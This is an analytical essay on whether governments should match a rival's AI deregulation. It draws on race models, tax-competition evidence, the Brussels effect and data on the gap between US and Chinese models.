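Which model fits AI better depends on whether knowledge makes an AI system safer as well as more powerful. Closing the gap may calm the race if the developer that catches up has learned how to control its systems. If it has learned only how to make them more capable, closing the gap takes away the leader's room for caution, as in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. A developer that copies a rival's AI system would probably gain its capabilities more easily than an understanding of its risks.

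Safer technology can also make the race more dangerous. In an example from Stafford and colleagues, one state leads, the other lags, and enmity is 0.3. When the most powerful version a state can build has more than about a 20% chance of causing disaster, neither state deploys it. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still holds back, but both states would deploy their most powerful version if it caught up. Below about 17%, both deploy it straight away. A safety advance that cut the risk of each deployment from 21% to 16% could therefore increase the overall risk, because states would start taking a risk they had avoided.

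Economists call this *risk compensation*. It gives governments a reason to be careful about relaxing a rule after partial progress in safety, since the rule may have been preventing more harm than the progress does. The effect ends once the technology is safe enough that both states would use it anyway. After that, every further improvement lowers the total risk. Bitter rivals reach this point sooner because they are already willing to deploy dangerous versions.

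The main results also hold with three states. The safest arrangement is one leader and two laggards when enmity or the performance of crude technology is low, and a three-way tie when both are high. A middle power could therefore make the world safer by helping a desperate laggard catch up, or by helping the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this as general advice, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. Misjudging the laggard would be dangerous, because helping one that had been too weak to gamble could bring it close enough to the leader to try.

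### Leader, close second and distant follower

These models suggest that a government's best reply depends on where the deregulating country stands in the race. The payoff formula of Emery-Xu and colleagues implies that a state's reaction slope is 1 minus enmity (*η*) times its rival's chance of winning, as long as the state's best safety level is between 0 and 1. With *η* at 0.9, a state in an even race has a slope of 0.55. When the gap in capability is 0.5, the leader's slope is 0.83 and the laggard's is 0.27.

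The table shows what happens when one state cuts its safety level by 0.1 and the other gives its best reply, with *m* at 10 as before.

| State that cuts its safety | Rival's reply | Risk before | Risk after the cut | Risk after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One of two equals** | Cuts by 0.05 | 78% | 85% | 86% |
| **Laggard, 0.5 behind** | Cuts by 0.08 | 53% | 65% | 63% |
| **Leader, 0.5 ahead** | Cuts by 0.02 | 53% | 59% | 59% |
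| **Follower, 1.5 behind** | None | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

When the leader deregulates, the laggard has little reason to follow. It was already taking large risks and was unlikely to win, so the leader's move changes the laggard's position only slightly. The world still becomes more dangerous because the country most likely to win has become less careful.

The leader reacts much more strongly when the laggard deregulates, because its own caution depends on its lead. Giving up some safety even lowers the overall risk slightly, from 65% to 63%, because the more reckless laggard becomes less likely to win. This is a reasonable argument for the leader to match part of a rival's deregulation, but not all of it, and any leader would like to believe that its own victory would be safer. In an even race, matching makes the outcome slightly worse.

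A distant follower can deregulate without provoking any reply. When the gap is above about 1.2, the leader does best to keep full safety even if the follower abandons all its precautions. Just below that gap, the leader's slope is close to 1, so it does best to match the follower's deregulation almost one for one. A leader may therefore ignore a follower's deregulation for years and then start matching it after a modest fall in its lead.

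Roussel and colleagues get a similar result for a complete pause. In an even race, a state would pause alone only if it considered loss of control more than about 8.9 times as bad as a safe victory was good. That threshold falls to about 1 for a state that would win 90% of the time if both sides took equal care. The other state would still race against a paused leader unless its own ratio was above about 3.7, because racing would raise its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. They call this situation "Subversion".

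All of this treats the two states' capabilities as separate, but followers learn from leaders. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from what spreads from the leader. If the leader stops, this help shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. A leader that keeps strict rules therefore slows its follower too, and has more time than its lead suggests. Likewise, a leader that deregulates speeds up its follower, which reduces the leader's advantage from deregulating. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, and a follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up.

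The calculations in the table also assume that only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both states invest less in safety, because each controls a smaller part of the total risk. A distant follower's deregulation would then matter directly, even if it had no chance of winning. That alone may make its rules on testing and containment worth other governments' attention.

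### Countries that don't have to race

Most countries compete with a few others much more than with the rest. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates up to about a thousand developers, each of which races only against those it is linked to. Each developer either follows safety precautions, which are costly and slow, or ignores them. Strategies that do well spread through the population.

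Suppose that ignoring safety makes development 1.5 times as fast and that the prize is within reach. If every developer competes with every other, and unsafe development carries a risk of disaster between about 33% and 78%, then unsafe development spreads even though developers as a group would do better to be safe. The result is almost the same if each developer is instead linked to the same small number of others. But if a few developers have many links and most have few, unsafe development becomes much less common. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulators could influence all developers through a well-connected minority.

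The AI powers do have very unequal connections, and the United States and China have the most influence over other countries' choices. The result is encouraging but hard to apply to governments, because there are only a handful of them, compared with a thousand developers in the model, and they don't simply copy whoever is doing best. In this model a disaster also harms only the developers that took the risk, whereas much of the concern about AI is about harm to everyone. Well-connected countries could presumably spread deregulation as well as caution.

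A country can also decline to race and use other countries' AI. Späth (2026) argues in *The Great AI Game* that there are two contests. The United States and China compete to be first, while every other country can get AI that is good enough for its strategic needs without developing the most advanced models, partly because open models have repeatedly caught up with the leaders within months. Almost no country can control every part of the supply chain, from chips to data centres, so in practice countries choose which dependencies to accept and on what terms, which Späth calls "managed dependency".

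Such a country has much less reason to deregulate for the sake of the race. With the payoffs used earlier for RAND's model, 10 for coming first and 4 for coming second, raising its chance of being first from zero to half a percent would add only 0.03 to its expected payoff, so even a small increase in accidents would outweigh the gain. When another country deregulates, such a country also has more reason to check the models it relies on from there.

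This option requires continued access to the leaders' technology. Späth expects the outcome to depend on how well companies can protect their best models from others that try to reproduce them cheaply. If the leaders close off their technology, a country that had planned to buy or copy AI may feel forced to build its own, and the number of contenders would grow again. Until then, a second-tier country's best reason to loosen its rules is probably to keep its companies and investors from leaving.

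## What changes when companies can move or must obey foreign rules?

A government may loosen its AI rules because it fears that companies will otherwise leave, even if it has no hope of winning the AI race. If every government does this, all of them can end up with looser rules than they would choose if companies couldn't move. Economists have studied this *race to the bottom* closely in taxation. Devereux's *Tax Competition* describes the standard model, in which capital moves between countries until it earns the same return after tax in all of them. A country that raises its tax drives some capital abroad, and its residents lose income. Governments therefore tax capital less, and provide fewer public services, than would be best for their residents.

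Safety rules can take the place of taxes in this argument. Suppose two countries each have a payoff of

0.8*s* − ½*s*² − 0.3(*s* − *m*),

where *s* is the country's strictness and *m* is the other country's. The last term is the value of the companies that leave the stricter country for the laxer one. Without it, each country would choose a strictness of 0.8. With it, each chooses 0.5. The table shows one country's payoff.

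| | Other country at 0.8 | Other country at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Strictness of 0.8** | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| **Strictness of 0.5** | 0.365 | 0.275 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries choose 0.5 and get 0.275 each. Neither attracts any companies from the other, and both would be better off if they both chose 0.8.

The reaction slope here is zero, because each country's best choice is 0.5 however strict the other is. Competition can therefore make rules too loose everywhere even if no government responds to further deregulation abroad. The slope becomes positive if each further step above a rival's strictness drives away more companies than the last. For example, if the payoff also falls by ½(*s* − *m*)², both countries still settle at 0.5, but if one then drops to 0.2, the other's best choice falls to 0.35.

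### When competition does no harm

*Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (Oates and Schwab, 1988) showed that competition for industry doesn't have to lower standards. In its model, local governments try to attract capital because it raises wages. Each sets a tax or subsidy on capital and a local environmental standard. If the residents are all workers with the same interests and decide by majority vote, they choose not to tax capital, and they set the standard where the benefit of a slightly cleaner environment equals its cost, which is also the best standard for society.

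The result depends on the zero tax, because a government that taxes capital gains revenue from each new factory and so has a reason to accept dirtier air to attract one more. Oates and Schwab find that standards can also go wrong when residents differ, for example when some live on wages and others don't.

AI powers don't meet these conditions. They tax companies' profits and value an AI industry for its military uses, so they lose more than wages when a developer leaves. The model's standard also protects only the local environment, whereas an AI disaster can harm people in other countries. A government that cared only about its own residents would therefore set rules too weak for the world even if no company could move. The result applies best to harm that stays within the country, such as bad advice from a chatbot in a local hospital.

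Some places can also keep strict rules because companies want to be there anyway. *What do we know about corporate tax competition?* (Devereux and Loretz, 2012) describes models in which companies gain from being close to one another, so a country that hosts a cluster can raise taxes on it until leaving becomes profitable. Similarly, if being near other developers is worth 5 to an AI company and moving abroad would save it 3 in safety work, it stays. The United States already hosts several leading developers, so it has less reason than most countries to loosen its rules for fear of relocation. Its case for loosening them has to depend mainly on the race with China.

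### Moving the work but not the customers

A company can often move regulated work abroad and keep selling to the same customers. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation* (2025), call this *evasion*. It is hard with cars, which a government can seize at the border, and much easier with digital services. For example, Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law allowed a fair use defence. Europeans could use the service, but European copyright law did not cover the copying.

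AI developers may have a reason to train their models outside the EU. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Lancieri and colleagues consider it an open question whether that law covers training done elsewhere.

Governments can respond by attaching their rules to something that the company can't move. After a court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to give the FBI access to emails stored in Europe, the US Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018. It required American companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they stored it. The AI Act similarly applies to providers outside the EU if their systems affect the EU market.

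A rule that applies to every company selling in a country, wherever the company is based, removes the main reason for a race to the bottom. A developer that moves from Paris to Texas still has to obey France's rule to sell in Paris, so France doesn't keep any companies by loosening it. In the two-country example, the 0.3 disappears and each country's best strictness returns to 0.8. The remaining danger for a strict country is that companies stop selling there.

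### The Brussels effect

A large market can set the standard for the whole world. When the EU required a common charging port, USB-C, Apple adopted it for iPhones everywhere, although it could have kept its own port in other countries. Lancieri and colleagues use this to illustrate the *Brussels effect*, in which companies voluntarily apply one power's strict rules in all their markets.

In this invented example, an AI company earns 25 a year in the EU and 75 elsewhere. The table shows what three responses to an EU rule would cost the company each year, with the cheapest in bold.

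| EU rule | Obey it everywhere | Make a European version | Leave the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests on the model itself | **8** | 15 | 25 |
| Labels on AI-generated images | 8 | **2** | 25 |
| Severe limits on training data | 40 | 30 | **25** |

Only the rule on safety tests spreads beyond Europe. If the United States had required the same tests and then repealed its rule, the company would keep testing and the model would not change, because testing is the least expensive way to deal with the European rule.

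According to Lancieri and colleagues, the Brussels effect requires a large market, a regulator able to enforce strict rules, customers who can't easily move out of its reach, and a product that is hard to divide into regional versions. It also fails if other governments care enough to insist on their own laxer standards. AI models in 2026 only partly meet these conditions.

The EU's market is large, but whether a company stays depends on the share of its profits it earns there. If the company in the table earned only 6 there, it would leave instead of running the tests. The EU's ability to enforce its rules is still largely unproven. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, reports that enforcement powers and transparency duties were in force by September 2026, but the EU had delayed its main requirements for high-risk systems by sixteen months.

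Developers can't avoid European rules by moving, because their European customers stay where they are, but they can withhold their products. Apple and Meta held back new AI models from Europe, citing unpredictable regulation. A company may also launch late, which costs less than leaving and gives it time to find out what a vague rule requires. Withholding a product puts the most pressure on European governments when no other developer offers anything similar. If others do, the company mostly loses customers to competitors.

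Whether a developer can comply with a country's AI rule only in that country depends on what the rule requires. Showing a label only to European users is easy, but training a large model twice is expensive. Rules on training and testing are therefore the most likely to affect users in other countries. Separating users by nationality can also be hard, which is why the American restriction on Anthropic's newest models temporarily made them unavailable to everyone.

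The comparison with phone chargers is probably weakest on the attitude of other governments. Few governments cared which charger a phone used, but many regard AI as a matter of national security. Suppose Washington made it costly for companies to apply European rules to American users, raising the cost of running the tests everywhere from 8 to 18. The company would then make a European version for 15 instead.

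Some evidence suggests that the AI Act already has influence abroad. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports research finding that nearly half of the companies that cite the Act in their governance disclosures have no legal duty to follow it. Citing a law is much easier than obeying it, so this is stronger evidence that companies pay attention to the Act than that they have made their products safer.

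If developers already run the EU's tests everywhere, the best strategies of third countries change. Britain, for example, can require the same tests without driving developers away, even after an American repeal, but it would gain little by doing so while the EU kept its own law. If the EU then dropped its tests, countries that had relied on them would lose their protection even though their own rules hadn't changed.

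### From evasion to fragmentation

In Lancieri and colleagues' game, the government first sets a rule, and companies then comply, evade it or withdraw. The government moves last and can tolerate evasion or act against it, for instance by extending its law to conduct abroad.

Such a game is easiest to solve by starting with the last decision. Suppose complying costs a company 10, leaving costs it 25, and evading costs it 4, plus a fine of 30 if the government pursues it. Evasion does 6 worth of harm to the country. If pursuit costs the government 3, it will pursue the company, which expects this and complies. If pursuit costs 9, the government tolerates evasion, so the company evades. If pursuit costs 3 but compliance costs 30, the company leaves. A government that foresees evasion or withdrawal may decide not to regulate.

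Lancieri and colleagues observe that companies evade rules relatively rarely, even when they could. One reason is that companies expect the government to respond, so a law on sales deters evasion only if the government is willing to pay for enforcement.

When companies can choose among several countries, they can also reward a government for lax rules. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, where technology companies brought well-paid jobs and exports, which encouraged the government to lower taxes and regulatory requirements further. Much of the harm fell on other EU countries. Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched Ireland's incentives.

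They expect one of four outcomes for the world, depending on how much governments disagree and how much companies lose by adapting their products to each country.

| Outcome | When it occurs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate national rules | Adapting products is cheap and governments tolerate some evasion | Consumer protection |
| Common rules by agreement | Different rules are costly and governments can bridge their disagreements | Competition law |
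| One power's rules everywhere | Companies want a single product and other governments don't object | Phone chargers |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever companies lose | Online content |

Lancieri and colleagues predict that AI regulation will fragment, with occasional bursts of cooperation. After Trump's order of January 2025, they argued that the United States had aligned its rules more closely with the interests of its own AI industry, and that China would probably take this as a reason to tighten its control over data and models. Governments that regard AI as vital to their security will accept worse or more expensive models to keep control. As these drawbacks grow, allied countries may agree on common rules, which would also isolate rivals such as China.

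The prediction is plausible, but the model doesn't quantify how costly fragmentation must become before allies cooperate. Laws can also diverge while products stay the same, since a company facing one strict law and several lax ones may find it cheapest to build a single AI model that meets the strict one. Common rules wouldn't necessarily be good, because companies could play governments off against each other until all of them agree on very little regulation, as Lancieri and colleagues warn.

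### How strongly countries reply to tax cuts

AI rules are too new for a good estimate of how much governments loosen them in response to each other. Corporate tax has a much longer record, and governments sometimes admit to competing over it. The British government said in 2010 that it wanted the most competitive corporation tax in the G20, and cut the rate from 28% to 20% over the next five years.

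Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2008), in *Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?*, studied 21 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, from 1982 to 1999. They estimated how each country's tax rate depended on the average rate of the others, allowing each country its own trend. Crivelli, De Mooij and Keen (2015), in *Base erosion, profit-shifting and developing countries*, report the result as a reaction slope of 0.7, meaning that when the other countries cut their headline rates by 10 percentage points, a country cut its own by 7 on average.

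In the simple model of a cascade, a slope of 0.7 multiplies the first cut by about 3.3, but the responses are spread over many countries. If one of 21 equally important countries cut its tax by 10 points, each of the others would eventually cut by only about 1.1. A very large country may have more influence. Exbrayat (2016), in *Does trade liberalization trigger tax competition?*, found that OECD governments adjust their rates towards those of countries with more people. Devereux and Loretz, however, see small countries as leading tax competition, especially the low-tax ones that joined the EU in 2004.

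The American tax cut of 2017 is an example of a large country moving first. Beer, Klemm and Matheson, economists at the International Monetary Fund, tentatively estimated that it would cost other countries an average of 1.6% to 4.5% of their tax revenue from multinational companies if they did nothing. If those countries cut their own taxes as they had in the past, the loss would rise to between 5.2% and 13.5%, so most of it would come from their own tax cuts.

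Devereux and colleagues found that countries reacted to each other's taxes only if they had no capital controls. This suggests they were competing for investment and not just following a trend toward lower taxes. An earlier version, Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2001), also found that countries with high taxes responded more strongly. If AI rules work in the same way, the strictest countries will loosen their rules most when others do.

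### Competition or a common cause?

Countries may also cut taxes together because the same events affect all of them. In *Tax Competition Among U.S. States*, Chirinko and Wilson (2011) examined this problem using data on 48 American states from 1965 to 2006. Like most earlier researchers, they found a positive slope with simpler methods. But the slope became negative once they accounted for delayed responses and for differences in how states respond to shared events, such as changes in the national economy. When some states cut their taxes on capital, the others tended to raise theirs.

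In their explanation, when a state's neighbours raise taxes, capital flows into the state and its residents become richer. The residents may prefer to spend the gain themselves and so choose a lower tax. The reverse happens when the neighbours cut taxes.

Devereux and Loretz note that American states also share their tax base with the federal government, which could explain part of the difference from countries. Their survey includes a European study that allowed for common shocks and still found a long-run reaction close to that of Devereux and colleagues. A positive slope between countries is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain, and an overlooked common cause would inflate the estimate. Similarly, if several governments loosen their AI rules in the same year, they may all be responding to slow growth or to lobbying by the same companies rather than to one another.

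Even a steep slope doesn't mean taxes fall to zero. Troeger, in *Tax Competition and the Myth of the 'Race to the Bottom'*, concludes that tax competition has had only minor effects on most OECD countries since the mid-1980s. Devereux points out that headline company tax rates have fallen, but revenue from company taxes has generally not fallen as a share of the economy.

Some of the competition between countries doesn't show up in their laws or headline tax rates. EU Tax Observatory's *The New Face of Corporate Tax Competition* (2025) reports that the average headline corporate tax rate fell from 23% to 21% over a decade, while the share of profits that multinationals actually paid in tax fell faster, from 20.8% to 18.1%. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, studied 135 countries over 17 years and found that labour standards fell in one country when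 they fell in others, more clearly in enforcement than in law. A government that wants to attract AI companies may likewise keep its AI law but inspect less, so counting repeals would understate how far deregulation has spread.

### Would AI rules respond more or less than taxes?

Countries could respond more strongly to each other's AI rules than to each other's taxes, because a country that loosens its rules may hope to gain speed in the AI race as well as investment. Software is also easier to supply from abroad than most goods. But a safety rule may cost a company much less than a tax on all its profits, and developers also choose countries for their electricity, chips and skilled staff. Safety rules protect residents directly, and residents lose that protection when a country removes the rules, even if the companies stay.

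A slope of 0.7 is probably too high for AI rules that follow sales, because a company gains little by moving away from them. The figure is more useful as a warning about rules that apply where developers work. Even there, timing matters, because a company can choose between countries before it builds a data centre but can't move the building afterwards. Devereux mentions that governments have a reason to raise taxes once an investment is in place, and they could tighten AI rules in the same way. Companies that expect this may demand legal guarantees before they build, and those guarantees would make it harder to restore strict rules later.

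A government can also compete only for the companies that can leave. Devereux explains that it can be efficient to tax mobile capital less than immobile capital. For AI, this would mean exempting the developers of the most powerful models but keeping the rules for hospitals and banks that use AI, since they can't move their patients and branches abroad. This would limit the loss of investment, but it would exempt the companies whose systems may be the most dangerous.

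Attaching rules to sales avoids much of this problem, but a foreign government may have no sale to regulate when a developer tests a dangerous model or uses it only inside the company. The government can still demand proof of careful development before it lets the company sell its other products, but this works only if the company needs that market.

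## Does loosening the rules buy a lasting lead?

If a country gains little by deregulating, its rivals have little reason to do the same. In RAND's model, coming first was worth 6 more than coming second, and a country gained 1.2 by matching its rival's deregulation. If matching raised its chance of coming first by only 5 percentage points, and the loser caught up so quickly that coming first was worth only 2 more, the gain would be 0.1, which even a slight increase in danger would outweigh.

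Supporters of deregulation in Washington tend to assume that the gains are large. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls this reasoning the *Regulation Sacrifice*. Abiri argues that it depends on three false premises: that a lead won through deregulation lasts, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that being first adds more to a country's security than hasty deployment takes away.

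### How long a lead lasts

Abiri's main evidence comes from the Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two AI models and vote for the better one. In January 2024 the best American model scored 9.3% higher than the best Chinese model, but by February 2025 the difference was 1.7%. On MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving, the American lead fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 during 2024. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China.

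The gap has since stopped closing. The Next Web (2026) reports an Arena gap of 2.7% in March 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and a model from China's ByteDance had 1,464. These percentages are hard to interpret because Arena scores, like chess ratings, have no natural zero. If every score were 1,000 points lower, the same 39-point gap would be 8.4%. The difference in points is more informative. By the usual formula for chess ratings, a 39-point lead means voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

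Voters' preferences are also a poor guide to the abilities that matter most for security. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that the best model with downloadable weights, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is as good at hacking and related skills as the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. That lag is about twice the three-month gap in general ability at the start of December, although the two estimates use different models and tests.

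Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of the tasks they can complete. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But such trends have reversed before. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), closed models' lead over open ones on the Arena grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026.

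So Abiri is right that followers soon match any particular capability, but by then the leader has usually moved on, so it can stay a few months ahead for years. American models have been ahead of Chinese ones since at least 2023. Whether this counts as a lasting lead depends on what a government wants from it. Staying three months ahead indefinitely may be enough for a country that wants to sell the best product, but it won't give a country a long period in which its rival has nothing comparable.

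Arbel and Tokson explain that AI capabilities spread quickly partly because releasing a model shows competitors that its approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but China's DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Anthropic has also documented more than 16 million exchanges with its models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, that it says three Chinese companies used to copy the models' abilities.

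Some technological leads do last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, two fields whose leaders have stayed ahead for decades. Those leads depend on factories, capital and manufacturing skill, which a rival can't acquire by studying the finished product.

### How much safety rules slow developers

China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, so it offers some direct evidence. Abiri reports that Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators completed a security assessment. That is twice as long as the present gap between the United States and China. But most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once the paperwork had become standard, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. The assessment delayed only the public release, so Baidu lost revenue and user feedback but could keep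 improving the model.

Abiri argues that good rules can speed companies up. Britain's financial regulator created a "sandbox" in which firms could test new products under supervision. The regulator authorised these firms 40% faster than usual, and those that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. In the United States, a 1992 law let the drug regulator charge companies fees. The median review of a new drug took 26.6 months before the law and about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022.

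These examples give Abiri limited support because they compare a fast regulator with a slow one, rather than regulated companies with unregulated ones. The sandbox firms may also have been more promising than their peers from the start. The examples do support a less drastic option than repeal, which is for a government worried about delay to give its regulator more staff and firm deadlines.

Environmental law is a closer test. Abiri cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage innovation in cleaner technologies. AI safety rules might likewise cost the industry little and lead to better ways of testing models. But a small effect on an industry's costs is weak evidence about a race between developers who are three months apart, because a six-week delay might barely affect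 the leading company's annual accounts and still use up half its lead.

The evidence on privacy law is also mixed. Anu Bradford, a scholar of EU regulation whom Abiri cites, argues that Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, is not the main reason its technology companies lag behind American ones. Bradford puts more weight on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets, but accepts that digital rules can impose real costs, especially on smaller firms.

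Compliance burdens smaller firms more because much of its cost is fixed. If a safety assessment costs €1 million, it takes up 10% of the budget of a company that spends €10 million a year, but 0.01% of the budget of one that spends €10 billion. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the EU's AI Act on similar grounds in 2021, citing fixed costs such as mandatory assessments. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules can do serious harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs.

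This is a good reason to exempt small companies from some duties, but a weaker reason to exempt the largest AI developers, which mostly determine a country's lead and can easily pay for tests. Still, a small company may later become the leader. Arbel and Tokson note that OpenAI was a small laboratory when it overtook Google, using a design that Google had published.

The rules most likely to affect a country's lead are those that hold back AI research itself. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too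 low. The estimated delay is short because Anthropic's other research continues.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period. The table compares the AI Futures Project's median estimates for these measures, assuming each wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress.

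| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| **14-day wait** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| **60- to 90-day wait** | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how long such a wait would delay superintelligence. They describe the delay as "only" 126 days, but that is longer than the American lead over China. If the United States alone imposed the wait, it could lose that whole lead, although China would probably slow down too, like the follower in Gan's model.

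The figure of two or three days is a model's forecast for a single training run at one company. A national rule could affect every developer in the country and many stages of their work, so the figure doesn't show that national safety rules barely slow development. It does suggest that the type of rule matters far more than how long it delays any one step. A duty to report test results, like the one in Biden's order, lets research continue, so dropping it probably gains a country very little time.

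### Chips, electricity and people

Other policies probably affect who leads more than deregulation does. In 2024, American companies attracted $109 billion of private investment in AI and Chinese companies $9.3 billion, according to Abiri. Ahmed's forecast that China could fall as much as nine months behind was about American restrictions on chips and distillation, not safety rules. Arbel and Tokson think a sustainable lead would come from chip design, chip-making machines, data centres and electricity.

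The Next Web reports that China has the stronger energy infrastructure and that the number of AI specialists moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. Abiri notes that 47% of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. To stay ahead, the United States might gain more by making it easier for such people to immigrate than by removing a testing requirement.

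The gap between companies under the same national rules can also be wider than the gap between the United States and China. By Raschka's measure, the best American model with downloadable weights, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December. Amazon may have cared more about low cost than top performance. American safety rules can't explain the gap, because the leading American developers face the same ones.

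The history of the Arena gap is weak evidence for or against deregulation, because chip supplies, investment and training methods were changing along with the rules. China caught up fastest while Biden's order was in force, which might suggest that the order held American companies back, although China had stricter binding rules of its own at the time. The American lead grew slightly after Trump revoked the order, which a supporter of deregulation could count as a success.

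### What a short lead is worth

Abiri accepts that the Regulation Sacrifice might be rational if being ahead for a year brought decisive benefits. Even a few months could be valuable if AI begins to speed up AI research. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

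Mozilla's figures can illustrate the effect. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 5.5 months, a developer that is three months ahead can handle tasks about one and a half times as long as its rival. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same three months would mean tasks eight times as long. A lead of a few months that seems trivial today could therefore become a very large gap in capability.

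Arbel and Tokson regard self-improving AI as a possible exception to their argument, but doubt that its growth would stay exponential. They expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow progress, and rivals to catch up once their own systems start to improve themselves. On this view, the leader's advantage would grow sharply and then shrink. The leader would still be far ahead for a few months, so what matters most is what it could do in that time.

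The most worrying case for a lasting lead is military. Späth calls the contest between the United States and China "genuinely first-past-the-post" and describes how much AI has already changed warfare. In February 2026, American planners used Anthropic's Claude and Palantir software to help select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. In tests, a team of 20 people using the system matched the speed and efficiency of a 2,000-person team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

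Such an advantage would be a strong reason not to fall far behind. But it comes from having advanced AI at all, and Iran is much further behind the United States than China is. The Iran example therefore does not show how much a three-month lead would be worth against a rival with nearly the same technology. Arbel and Tokson also doubt that even radically advanced AI could neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, because many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks.

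A lead can also give a country time to be cautious. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for slowing down, but also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Amodei wants the United States to keep its restrictions on chip exports, which would slow China without removing safety rules at home. Lifland objects that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. If Lifland is right, a lead gained through deregulation could give the country time for only a fraction of the safety work it needs.

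How much deregulation harms security depends on the threat. Abiri considers disinformation and hacking in the near term, biological weapons over the next few years, and loss of control after that. The argument is strongest for biological weapons. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders for dangerous sequences, and a country that requires screening is safer whether or not it leads in AI, because a three-month lead over China would not stop a terrorist from ordering those sequences from a domestic company.

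Abiri's argument is weaker for disinformation. A requirement for American developers to label the images their models produce would not bind a foreign agency that uses downloaded Chinese weights, though rules for the social media platforms that spread the images could still help. Abiri also tends to compare deregulation with rules that work well. A government would give up less by repealing a law that is poorly enforced.

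On the risk of losing control of AI, supporters of racing argue that democracies must build very powerful AI first so that it reflects their values. Abiri replies that a country that wins by rushing may be unable to keep its system secret, and less scrupulous governments could then steal and modify it. Those rivals would then have a dangerous system that they could not have built so soon.

### Is there a race at all?

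Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI competition has no endpoint. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 compares it to the space race, which had a clear end when astronauts landed on the Moon. A country that builds the best AI system this year still has to compete next year. To win permanently, it would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation, and few politicians who talk about winning say they mean this.

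The objection is convincing for most commercial AI, where customers can switch to whichever model suits them. It is less convincing for people who expect the first superintelligence to settle the contest. Späth takes a reasonable middle position, which is that the United States and China may be in something like a race, while most other countries are not.

Governments can act on the belief that they are in a race, even if that belief is wrong. The Action Plan, whose title begins "Winning the Race", called for cutting "red tape". A 2023 draft of China's generative AI rules would have required a licence before release, but the final version dropped this requirement. Abiri cites scholars who think the wish to compete has shaped Chinese regulation. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* say companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

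A government may therefore have to expect a rival to deregulate even when it thinks the rival will gain nothing by it. But the rival's belief that deregulation helps doesn't make its developers any faster, so the belief alone is not a reason to copy the policy. The belief matters more if it also leads the rival to spend more on chips and power stations, because that spending can change who is ahead. The other country can respond with its own investment, without repealing any safety rules.

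## What did other governments do after the United States loosened its rules?

The United States loosened its federal AI rules in 2025 and began to add voluntary safety measures in 2026. Over the same two years, the EU delayed part of its AI Act, Britain put off a planned law, Canada let one lapse, and China, South Korea and Japan brought in new rules. So other governments did not simply copy the United States, and those that became less strict may have had their own reasons.

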